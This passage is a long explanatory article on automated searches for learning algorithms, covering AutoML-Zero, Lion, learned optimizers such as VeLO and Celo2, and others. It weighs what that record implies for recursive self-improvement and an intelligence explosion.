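# What the record of automated algorithm search implies for recursive self-improvement

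## What would it mean for an AI system to improve itself by searching for algorithms?

In recursive self-improvement, each improved AI system is better at producing the next improvement. The idea began as a thought experiment in the 1960s. Automated algorithm search is an engineering practice in which a program proposes many candidate learning algorithms, or changes to one, scores each of them and builds on the best. Researchers have run such searches since about 1990, at first with simulated evolution and later with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gradient-based methods and language models. These searches are relevant to recursive self-improvement because most of an AI system's abilities come from the algorithm that trained it, so a program that finds a better one is doing, on a small scale, the work of the people who build AI.

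A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a trained model. Most of the searches discussed here concern neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. The learning algorithm for a neural network has four main parts. The architecture is the pattern of connections. The objective measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The update rule is the formula for changing the weights after each batch of data. The schedule sets how long training lasts and how large the weight changes are at each stage.

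### A search in miniature

Take the smallest possible network: one input x, one weight w, and an output o equal to w times x. The input is 1 and the correct output, the target t, is also 1, so the weight ought to end at 1. It starts at 0. Suppose we want a program to find the update rule, and we allow it any rule of this form:

change in w = ½ (a·x·t + b·x·o + c·t·o), where a, b and c are each −1, 0 or 1.

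The program begins with a = 1 and the other two numbers at 0, a rule that adds half of input times target at every step. It proposes a new candidate by changing one number at random, say b from 0 to −1. The rule is now ½·x·(t − o), known in textbooks as the delta rule, which corrects the weight in proportion to the remaining error. The program runs both rules. Under the original, the weight goes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and keeps growing. Under the delta rule, it goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and approaches 1. The program scores each rule by its error after four steps, which is 1 for the original and about 0.06 for the delta rule. It keeps the delta rule, changes another number and repeats the process. Every search in the record contains this loop of proposing, running, scoring and keeping candidates, however elaborate the rest of the search is.

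The search space is the set of candidates that a search can express. Here it holds 27 rules, few enough to try them all. Seven more terms in the formula would bring it to 59,049, and AutoML-Zero, a Google project that assembled whole learning programs out of basic arithmetic, had a space far too large to enumerate. The program above could never find a rule that keeps a memory of earlier changes, as many practical update rules do, because no setting of a, b and c can express one. People choose the space, so they do part of the design before the search starts.

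The evaluator is the test that gives each candidate its score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement, so a version counts as better only relative to some evaluator. In the toy search, with input and target both fixed at 1, the rule ½·t·(x − o) behaves exactly like the delta rule and earns the same score. If the target changes to 2, the delta rule still reaches the target, but the other rule's output stays at 1. An evaluator with a single task therefore cannot distinguish a general method from one that happens to fit that task. The philosopher David Chalmers ran a real search of this kind around 1990, described in *The Evolution of Learning*. He encoded the learning mechanisms of single-layer networks as artificial genes, and selection favoured those that did well across diverse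 environments.

Scoring also uses most of the compute, meaning the arithmetic that the hardware performs. Nobody can tell from a formula alone how well a new algorithm will train a large network, so each score requires a training run. If one full run occupies a machine for a day, 10,000 candidates occupy it for 27 years. Researchers therefore use a proxy, such as accuracy after a short run of a small model, which takes less compute and stands in for the result that matters. At ten minutes per candidate, the 27 years shrink to about 69 days. But a proxy can favor the wrong algorithm. If the toy search had stopped after two steps, the original rule would have been at exactly 1, with no error, and the delta rule at 0.75, so the program would have kept the original rule.

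Better guesses can also shorten a search. Under the rule used in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), a candidate that the searcher gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right should get at most a thousandth of the total time, including the time to create, run and test it. The search is therefore shorter when the searcher gives the right candidate better odds. The toy program has no such odds. It is a blind search, which changes candidates by random or fixed rules that take no account of what the changes mean. In a language-model-guided search, a language model writes the new candidates, usually after being given earlier ones and their scores.

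### Good's machine and Schmidhuber's thesis

These searches are of wider interest because of a scenario that the British statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

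Good's premises could all hold without producing an explosion if each machine could design a slightly better successor but the resources required rose steeply with each generation. Yudkowsky, who thinks an explosion plausible, argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the open problem is how much further improvement a system gets when it uses a given improvement to improve itself again. Good's argument does not require a single program to rewrite its own code, though people sometimes suppose it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the idea as a technological feedback process that could run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers.

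Good offered no mechanism, but Schmidhuber (1987) proposed one in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*. He wrote in the abstract that a system that learns how to learn should view every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. He started from genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, varies them by mutation and recombination, and retains the fittest. Usually a person writes the procedure that varies the programs, and that procedure never changes. The toy search has the same limitation, because after a million rounds it would still be flipping one number at random. According to Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, the thesis applied genetic programming to itself, so that the methods of variation also evolved, with a further level above that one and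 another above it.

The thesis provides little evidence. Its author acknowledges in the abstract that the experiments do not show concrete cases of self-reference and that the machines of the day were clearly too weak to make such cases likely. The thesis adds to Good's account the idea of looking for the loop in the part of a system that produces the changes.

### Single, inherited and recursive gains

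A search can succeed without any recursion. If the toy program finds the delta rule and its owner trains one network with it, that network works better, but the next search starts from the same place as this one, with the same kind of random changes and the same compute per test.

An inherited gain also benefits the next system or search round, as when a new search starts from the delta rule or the next generation of networks trains with it. Much ordinary technical progress works this way, and it can look more explosive than it is. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example. A machine receives a string of ones and zeros that grows by one digit per round, and each time it must report whether the number of ones is odd. Working from scratch on a string of n digits takes n + 1 steps. Starting from the previous answer takes 2, because only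 the new digit matters. Over 100 rounds, that makes 200 steps instead of 5,150. The saving grows with every round, but each round still takes 2 steps, so inheritance makes longer strings feasible without reducing the work needed for the next round.

Good's intelligence explosion needs recursive gains, meaning gains that make later ones easier to find. Under Sunehag's test, a gain is recursive if the system contributed to producing its successor and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. He measures each improvement against the system that produced it rather than a fixed target, because any better system will find an old target easier, even if the next advance is no easier. His definition of recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue down a line of systems, so a single one is not enough.

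An algorithm that reduces the compute needed for training is a hard case to classify, and probably the most important one for algorithm search. Suppose a search spends 1,000 test runs, each using one unit of compute, and finds a method that halves the compute needed for training. Later searches use the method in their own test runs, so each run now takes half a unit. Finding the next comparable improvement then takes 750 units if it requires 1,500 runs, but 1,500 units if it requires 3,000. Whether the discovery is a recursive gain or merely an inherited one therefore depends on how quickly good ideas become scarce.

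Fast progress does not settle the matter either. Sunehag observes that a field can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work than the last, if the field gains enough computers and contributors.

Surveys of the subject make much the same distinction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about robots, separates the learner, which does the task, from the improver, which selects experience, builds feedback and produces updates. The survey requires evidence that a rewritten improver is better than the old one. An experimenter has to start the same learner under each improver, give both the same budget, and find larger gains under the new one on independent tests. This requirement is sensible because a system can revise its own training procedure without improving it, or can make it worse.

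By this standard, most of the older methods fall short of recursion, largely because of how they are designed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares the standard forms of these methods with recursive self-improvement and finds a fixed part in each. In automated machine learning, the search rule stays as its designers wrote it. In meta-learning, where a system trains on many problems to learn how to learn, the rule for updating the meta-learner is fixed. Learned optimizers, which are neural networks that compute the weight updates for other networks, are a borderline case. Training one produces an update rule, which is certainly part of an improver, but this doesn't show that the optimizer then helps to make a better optimizer.

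Schmidhuber's 2002 experiments come closer than most. His program first searched for a general solver for a simple pattern of symbols, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. It then searched for a solver for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. It reused the earlier solution to find a piece of code that reset the odds on which instructions to try next, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. The earlier discovery sped up the later one, but Schmidhuber had picked the two families of tasks and put the easier one first to teach the program about recursion. The result is therefore one step of the required kind, still some way from a self-sustaining sequence.

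### Two readings of the record

People who look at this history draw opposite lessons from it.

On one reading, machines have been improving learning algorithms for decades, so the loop of self-improvement has already begun. Schmidhuber (2017), in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, contrasts Good's "informal remarks" with his own "concrete algorithms" for recursive self-improvement, which he dates to 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003. The modest results of this early work are only weak evidence against this view, because a sound idea may have to wait for better hardware. Schmidhuber blamed weak machines in his 1987 thesis, and in 2020 he wrote that compute had been 100,000 times as expensive at the time of his self-modifying systems of the 1990s. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about open-ended improvement, but they agree that parts of the loop are now engineering practice. They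 point to systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which language models write candidate programs and whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

On the other reading, the same decades are evidence against a takeoff. Machines have searched for better learning algorithms since about 1990, and no takeoff has followed. If the process were self-reinforcing, each search should have made the next one easier, and the effect should be noticeable by now. The AI researcher François Chollet has disputed the story in which a first "seed AI", slightly better than people at solving problems, designs better AIs and sets off the loop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) disputes the validity of his arguments but does not claim to make the whole case for an explosion. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*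 (2026) gives the sceptical reading some support from within the field. It holds that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. It finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing updates, but none yet that accelerate reliably.

The old searches used a fixed search rule, and both sceptics and believers in recursive self-improvement can cite this fact. Sceptics can argue that the searches were therefore never the start of a self-improvement loop. Believers can reply that searches that never modified their own workings had no way to take off, so their failure to do so is little evidence about systems that can modify themselves.

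## What have searches found when they built learning algorithms from simple operations?

A symbolic search builds candidate formulas or programs from simple operations such as addition and multiplication. The result is a formula or a page of code that people can read, simplify and use on other problems. The searches that improved on existing methods started from substantial human work. One search started from almost nothing, and it mostly rediscovered what people already knew.

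### Update rules for very small networks

The toy search for the delta rule closely resembles an experiment Chalmers ran around 1990. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes his update rule as a weighted sum of signals available at the connection, with the coefficients encoded as a bit string. Chalmers used simulated evolution to search for good coefficients and found several successful learning rules, including the delta rule.

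With more than one input, the delta rule changes each weight in proportion to its input times the error. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, the target is 1 and the output is 0.4. The error is 0.6, so the rule raises the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, because an input of zero had no effect on the output. As in the toy search, the rule is a weighted sum with coefficients of 1 and −1, so it was already in Chalmers's search space. He had chosen the single-layer network, the signals and the form of the sum, and the evolutionary search found the coefficients.

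Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier let the form of the formula vary too. Their 1994 search, as Real and colleagues describe it, used genetic programming on formulas drawn as trees, with the available signals as leaves and the four arithmetic operations as branching points. In the delta rule's tree, one branching point subtracts the output from the target, and another multiplies the result by the input. A mutation can change the subtraction to a division or add a new branch, so the search can produce formulas that nobody listed in advance. But people still designed the network, which had four neurons. More than twenty years later, in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bello, Zoph and colleagues wrote that genetic programming was slow and needed many heuristics to work well. They cite a 2016 experiment whose networks had only about 100 weights.

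### How AutoML-Zero built whole programs

AutoML-Zero removed most of these starting assumptions. Real and colleagues started their evolutionary search with only a small memory and 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, covering arithmetic, trigonometry, vectors and matrices, averages, and random numbers. They supplied no network, gradient or update rule. They also left out derivatives on purpose, so a program that learns by following a gradient had to construct the gradient itself.

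Each candidate has three functions. Setup runs once and fills in starting values. Predict reads an example and writes an answer to a fixed place in memory. Learn also has access to the correct answer, and it can change what is in memory. The memory holds single numbers (s0, s1 and so on), vectors, which are lists of numbers (v0, v1), and matrices, which are tables of numbers (m0, m1). All of them start at zero. In this notation, a program that trains a linear model with the delta rule looks like this:

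```
Setup:    s3 = 0.1
Predict:  s1 = dot(v1, v0)
Learn:    s2 = s0 - s1
          s2 = s2 * s3
          v2 = s2 * v0
          v1 = v1 + v2
```

Here v0 is the input, s0 the correct answer, s1 the prediction and v1 the list of weights. Predict multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Learn computes the error, scales it by a learning rate of 0.1, multiplies it by the input and adds the product to the weights.

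To score a candidate, the evaluator runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on held-out examples. It repeats this on several tasks and takes the median result.

The search method, regularized evolution, keeps a population of programs. In the main experiments, each process had a population of 100 programs, all empty at the start. In every cycle, the method deletes the oldest program, however good it is, then draws ten others at random and copies the most accurate of them, usually with a mutation. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, fills a whole function with random instructions, or changes a single argument, such as the place in memory that an instruction reads from.

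Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues tested random programs on the problem of fitting a linear formula. Even after they made the search easier by fixing the length of each function and allowing only the operations that a known solution uses, only about one program in ten million beat the hand-designed reference. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on this problem. In *AutoML-Zero*, a blog post about the project, Real and Liang (2020) wrote that evolution can be tens of thousands of times faster than random sampling where good programs are even rarer.

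The search therefore needed tests that take a fraction of a millisecond. The tasks came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, and each task was to tell two of the classes apart. A random projection reduced every picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Half of the processes worked on handwritten digits instead, for variety. The researchers used 36 of the 45 possible pairs of classes for the search and kept nine for choosing among the winners.

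The search also avoided repeated work. It trained each new program for ten steps, tested it on ten examples and used the twenty predictions as a fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the search reused that program's score. With such shortcuts, one processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The main experiments ran 10,000 processes on ordinary cores, typically for five days. If every core had kept up the reported rate, an experiment of that length would have covered 9 to 43 trillion programs, including duplicates and programs that the evaluator stopped early.

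### What AutoML-Zero rediscovered

In one experiment, the researchers labelled the data with a "teacher", a two-layer network with random weights. When they tested programs on a single teacher, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants. With 100 teachers, no single set of constants fits them all, and evolution produced code that learns the weights. The code implements backpropagation, the standard method of training networks with several layers. Backpropagation carries the output error back through the later weights to work out how to change the earlier ones. This is an impressive result for random edits, but the researchers had limited the operations to those that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, so the search started with the right parts and had to find how to arrange them.

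They lifted this restriction for the image tasks. Real and Liang recount that the search first produced linear models with fixed weights, then a flawed form of gradient descent. Later mutations repaired it, and a series of refinements followed. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on the held-out pairs of classes. The researchers then retuned the best program's constants for full-size images and compared it with two standard methods. They gave each standard method as much compute for tuning as they had used to find and tune the evolved program.

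| Source of the two-class tasks | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The evolved program adds noise to its input, multiplies two noisy copies of the input together through a matrix of weights, and scales each gradient to a standard length. It also makes predictions with the sum of all the weights it has had during training. This last technique matters most, and removing it lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. The program's Predict function ends by swapping in the summed weights, and its Learn function begins by swapping the ordinary ones back. The swap has no effect during training, when the two functions alternate, but the summed weights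 stay in place during validation, when the evaluator calls only Predict.

Researchers already knew versions of these techniques. Summing the weights, for example, leads to the same predicted class as averaging them, a method used in the early 2000s and before. The baseline was also weak. AutoML-Zero's search space could not express convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, or batch normalization, which rescales signals using statistics from many examples. Real and colleagues describe both as crucial to the best models of the time. The table therefore shows a gain over simple networks. Real and Liang acknowledged that they had not yet evolved fundamentally new algorithms.

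More encouragingly, the search evidently adapted to the task and did not just arrive at the same few tricks each time. Real and colleagues started from the working two-layer network, changed the tasks, and looked at what evolved. When they cut the number of passes over the data from 100 to 10, a gradually falling learning rate, which helps when training has to be quick, appeared in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 control runs. When they cut the number of examples from 800 to 80, a form of random noise that discourages memorization appeared in 8 of 30 runs and in none of the controls.

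People still had a lot of work to do after the search. The raw code was full of instructions with no effect, and software could delete only some of them. The researchers found the rest by removing pieces and measuring the loss. They also had to repair what they call hyperparameter coupling. In some programs the learning rate equaled the length of a certain vector, which happened to be a good value on the small search tasks. On larger inputs the length changed and accuracy could collapse. To fix this, someone had to read the code and replace the expression with a constant.

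Real and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis as a forerunner but write that they dropped its requirement that programs improve themselves. Their search used the same three kinds of mutation from the first day to the fifth.

### Neural Optimizer Search

Other researchers at Google took the network as given and searched only for its update rule, or optimizer. An optimizer uses the gradient, which measures how steeply the error rises as each weight increases. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Many rules also use momentum, a running average of recent gradients. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a second running average, of the squared gradients. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which evens out the size of the steps.

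Bello and colleagues used a neural network, the controller, to write candidate rules as short strings. Each group of five symbols picks two quantities, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it with the accuracy that a small image network reached after five passes through the data under the proposed rule. One test took less than ten minutes, and a search usually finished within a day on 100 processors.

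The search started with far more sophisticated building blocks than AutoML-Zero's. They included the gradient, its square and cube, running averages of all three, ready-made schedules for reducing the learning rate, and even the complete updates of Adam and a similar optimizer, RMSProp. The search combined these into new update rules. The best known, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by e, about 2.7, if its sign matches that of its running average, and divides it by e otherwise. A weight therefore moves faster when the current gradient points in the same direction as recent ones. A related rule, AddSign, doubles the gradient when the signs agree and skips the step when they disagree.

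Bello and colleagues tried these rules on problems that the search had not used. PowerSign raised an image classifier's accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9% and improved a translation system by half a point on the standard scale. It lost to Adam on a small language-modelling task, though the researchers note that they had first tuned the settings with Adam. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with various optimizers. PowerSign and AddSign both scored more than a percentage point below AdamW, a variant of Adam. Testing rules for five passes on a tiny network had been enough to find plausible ones, but not ones that stayed competitive on these newer models.

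Unlike the evolutionary searches, Neural Optimizer Search used a neural network as its controller, so a newly found optimizer could in principle have trained the next controller, making the search recursive. Bello and colleagues trained the controller with Adam in all their experiments. Even a better controller would not have removed most of the compute, which went into testing candidate optimizers.

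### Lion

Chen and colleagues argued that earlier searches had been too narrow. In the 2017 search space, for example, no candidate could change how the running average works. They returned to evolving programs, with 45 mathematical functions and mutations much like AutoML-Zero's, but filled the initial population with copies of AdamW instead of empty programs. They had good reason, since the best of more than two million random programs they tried on a task that needed little compute still performed much worse than AdamW.

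Each test trained a reduced model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU V2, an early version of Google's AI chip. One search ran on 100 of these chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Most duplicated earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. The researchers ran five searches and then another round that started from the best program found so far, which brought the total to about 3,000 chip-days.

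They then selected programs in stages. A promising program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times as large as the original before they tried it on one 100 times as large. Few programs got that far, which limited the compute spent on the larger tests. The stages were necessary because the final uses could be more than 10,000 times as large as the tests in the search.

The program that came out still needed editing by hand, and the details show how the work was divided. With g for the gradient and m and v for two stored quantities, its core was:

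m = 0.899·v + 0.101·g  
v = 1.109·m − 0.109·g  
update = m / √(m²)

The researchers recognised the last line as a roundabout way of writing the sign of m, which is +1 or −1. They also saw that the first two lines collapse into one. With 0.9 and 1.1 as the constants, the new v is 1.1·(0.9·v + 0.1·g) − 0.1·g, which equals 0.99·v + 0.01·g, an ordinary running average. (The unrounded constants give 0.997 and 0.003, an average with a memory about three times as long, so the tidy value of 0.99 owes something to people as well.) They deleted three further functions, one because the next step overwrote its result and two because removing them did no harm. What remained was Lion:

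direction = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)  
new weight = w − η·(direction + λ·w)  
new m = 0.99·m + 0.01·g

Here m is the running average, η is the learning rate and λ·w is weight decay, which pulls the weight toward zero and was already part of AdamW. Suppose m is 0.5 and the latest gradient is −2. The sum is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, so the direction is +1 and the weight goes down, although the latest gradient alone would have pushed it up. If the gradient is −20, the sum is negative and the weight goes up by a step of the same size. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

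Sign-based updates were not new either, since people had designed such optimizers by hand as early as 1993. Lion is distinctive in using two rates, one for choosing the direction and a slower one for updating the average. When Chen and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a one-rate version, it reached about 78.2% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion. This is good evidence that the search contributed something its designers did not already have. In the researchers' own experiments, Lion's results ranged from a fivefold reduction in compute on one image task to no difference in how well language models predicted text from a very large dataset.

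Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space was biased toward rules like AdamW and lacked the functions for advanced second-order methods, which also use information about how the gradient changes. Lion's gain does little to speed up another search for optimizers, because each candidate has to train the test network by its own rule. Lion could serve as the starting program for a later search, as AdamW did for this one, or reduce the training compute in a search for something else, such as an architecture. Neither use would improve how that search chooses mutations.

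### A formula for reinforcement learning

The same approach works on objectives. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a network estimates an action's value Q, the total reward that should follow from it. The DQN algorithm trains the network to reduce δ², the squared gap between Q and a target Y, which combines the reward just received with an estimate of later reward. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes et al., 2021) searched for a better objective than δ².

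People supplied the ingredients. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020), which extends a framework of this type, lists them: the current state, action, reward and next state, the network's parameters, a few constants, and operations such as addition and taking a maximum. Co-Reyes and colleagues started one search from DQN's own objective and used three small environments, a simulated moon landing and two grid worlds with hazards. It produced DQNClipped, which pushes Q down when the estimate rises too far above the target. Another search produced the simpler DQNReg:

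objective = δ² + k·Q, where k is a small positive constant.

For a fixed target Y, this expression is smallest when Q equals Y − k/2, so the added term pushes every estimate slightly below its target. The search had added one useful term to an existing formula, and the term's effect is easy to see. The researchers point out that both formulas are related to algorithms that people had recently designed.

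### Symbolic search since 2025

Searches of this kind still take a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), which compares several ways to find such algorithms automatically, leaves direct symbolic search out of its experiments for this reason. Lion's search evaluated about 30,000 functions in one run even though it started from hand-made optimizers, and in reinforcement learning each evaluation usually requires running a computationally intensive simulation. Graphics processors don't help much because they are efficient when many candidates perform the same sequence of operations, and each symbolic program has a different sequence.

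*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a new optimizer, found by evolutionary search, that takes sign-based steps, as Lion does, but keeps part of Adam's method for adapting the step size. The paper presents the return of sign-based steps as independent evidence that they work. This evidence is weak, because evolution can only select a sign operation that the search space can express, and Lion was well known by 2025. The evolved settings are also open to doubt. Adam's average of squared gradients usually has a memory of about 1,000 steps, which the evolved rule shortened to about 16. But each test run lasted only 500 steps, too few for the longer memory to show any advantage, and the paper calls for checks on longer training.

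## Have systems that learn how to learn beaten hand-designed methods?

Lion fits on three lines, and a reader can see what each line does. Other researchers gave up this readability and made the learning rule itself a neural network, which they train on many learning problems. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* finds that symbolic formulas scale badly to rules that need a memory or many input signals, so this kind of meta-learning suits those rules. In supervised training, where each example comes with its correct answer, learned optimizers have beaten Adam in many tests but have not clearly overtaken the best hand-designed optimizers. In reinforcement learning, a learned rule from Google DeepMind has outscored the hand-designed ones on a standard benchmark.

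### The inner and outer loops

The inner loop is ordinary training. At each step the learned rule U takes in the gradient g, often with other measurements, and outputs a change to the model's weights φ:

new φ = φ − U(g, …; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the rule's own network, which stay fixed while the model trains. The outer loop then scores the trained model, estimates which small change to θ would have improved the score, makes that change and starts again with a fresh model.

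In the earlier one-weight network, let the target be 1 and the starting weight 0. If the rule closes a fraction θ of the remaining gap at every step, the gap after n steps is (1 − θ)ⁿ. With θ = 0.3, four steps leave a gap of 0.24. The outer loop tries 0.2, which leaves 0.41, and 0.4, which leaves 0.13, so it raises θ.

Long runs make this much harder. At θ = 1.9, every step overshoots the target but shrinks the gap by a tenth, while at θ = 2.1 every step widens it by a tenth. After four steps the gaps are 0.66 and 1.46, which is a useful comparison, but after 100 steps they are about 0.00003 and 13,800. A slope measured near the boundary between shrinking and widening is almost useless for deciding which way to move θ. Real learned optimizers have the same problem in many dimensions, because the gradient of the final loss with respect to θ contains a product of one factor per training step,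 and such products tend to explode or vanish.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), the largest project of this kind, therefore estimated the gradient with evolution strategies. This method shifts θ by small random amounts, trains models under the shifted rules, and compares their final losses. Averaging over many shifts smooths out the extreme sensitivity, but even one comparison requires complete training runs. A variant uses less compute by splitting each run into segments of, say, 50 steps and adjusting θ after each segment.

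Long runs remain difficult even with segments. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that a rule's errors accumulate, so training usually fails late, while the standard procedure keeps restarting from fresh models. Much of the compute therefore goes to early steps that the rule already handles well.

### From one network to VeLO

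In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell used gradient descent for the outer loop. They trained an LSTM, a network with an internal memory, on many small learning problems and then froze its weights. The network could still learn new functions from examples, because it learned by changing the contents of its memory.

In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues separated the update rule from the model it trained. Their LSTM took in the gradient for one weight of another network and output the change to that weight. Because the same LSTM updated every weight, they could apply it to networks of different sizes.

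VeLO, from Google, scaled up this idea. A rule that runs separately on every weight has to be tiny, or it slows training too much, so Metz and colleagues split theirs into two levels. A tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, computes the update for each weight. A larger LSTM, with 512 units, runs once for each block of weights and generates the weights of the tiny networks from the current training loss, the fraction of training completed and averages over the block. This design let VeLO learn its own learning-rate schedule, in which steps grew early in training and shrank towards the end.

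The training tasks were random combinations of a model type, a dataset and an objective. They included training image networks, transformers and other learned optimizers. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks by measuring how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on every task, over four times as many on about half of them and over 16 times as many on 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, each tuned differently. However, the tasks resembled those used in meta-training, and each took less than an hour on one accelerator.

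The researchers reported that VeLO fell behind once models exceeded about 500 million parameters (weights), and that an 8-billion-parameter language model trained unstably. VeLO's advantage also shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

### The independent re-test of VeLO

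Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, so it has to save a lot of compute afterwards to justify that. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does on four workloads from the industry consortium MLCommons: classifying photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting properties of molecules. Metz and colleagues had compared VeLO only with Adam on the MLCommons benchmark. Rezk and colleagues compared it with five hand-designed optimizers, all at default settings.

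Every optimizer had to reach a fixed performance target on each workload, and its score depended on how long it took. An optimizer that is fastest on all four workloads scores 1, and one that never reaches a target in time scores 0.

| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
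| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, shorter plan | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The other two optimizers, both forms of gradient descent with momentum, scored 0 throughout. With a time limit, Adam reached the training target on all four workloads. VeLO reached it only on the molecule workload, where it took 13,215 seconds and Adam took 9,277.

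The last row of the table concerns the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. A user has to set the number of training steps in advance, and VeLO cuts the loss sharply near the end of the run. Rezk and colleagues tried setting it to both the full number of steps and 75% of it. VeLO reached the training target for advertisements only with the shorter setting and the target for molecules only with the full one, so the number of steps does need tuning.

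VeLO compares better on the held-out validation data. On the photographs, Adam fitted the training data better (98.6% accuracy against 97.4%), but VeLO got more held-out pictures right (72.9% against 69.9%). Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely on workloads where a close fit hurts. That is plausible, and simple remedies such as stopping training early might have given Adam the same benefit. Still, users mostly care about held-out data, and four workloads are few. The re-test disproves the idea that VeLO is several times faster everywhere, but it doesn't show that VeLO is useless.

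### Learned optimizers in 2026

Later work has reduced the compute needed for meta-training to almost nothing. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks of classifying 8-by-8-pixel images. They scaled every update to a standard length and left the learning rate to the user, so the network had to learn only the direction of each step. The resulting rule trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as large as the networks in its meta-training, and beat both AdamW and VeLO.

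Much of Celo2 is hand-designed, though. It borrows a step called orthogonalization from Muon, an optimizer that people designed in 2024. Muon takes the running average of the gradients for a matrix of weights and evens out its directions, so that rare directions count for more. Celo2 does the same to the output of its learned network. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in orthogonalizing a learned update instead of a plain running average. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but by the end the learned update gave almost no advantage, with final losses of 3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon.

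Huang and colleagues then improved the meta-training. They save a model's state when its loss is lowest and often restart from there, so that more compute goes into the later steps where failures occur. Their rule also starts by imitating a hand-designed optimizer, and the imitation fades out as the rule improves. A new version of Celo2 that first imitated Muon beat it on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. Three model sizes are too few to establish a trend, although VeLO's advantage also faded as models grew.

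*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an optimizer that works on language tasks for 100,000 steps after meta-training on runs of only 160 steps. Its main comparison is with Adam and plain gradient descent, so it is unclear how the optimizer would perform against Muon.

### DiscoRL

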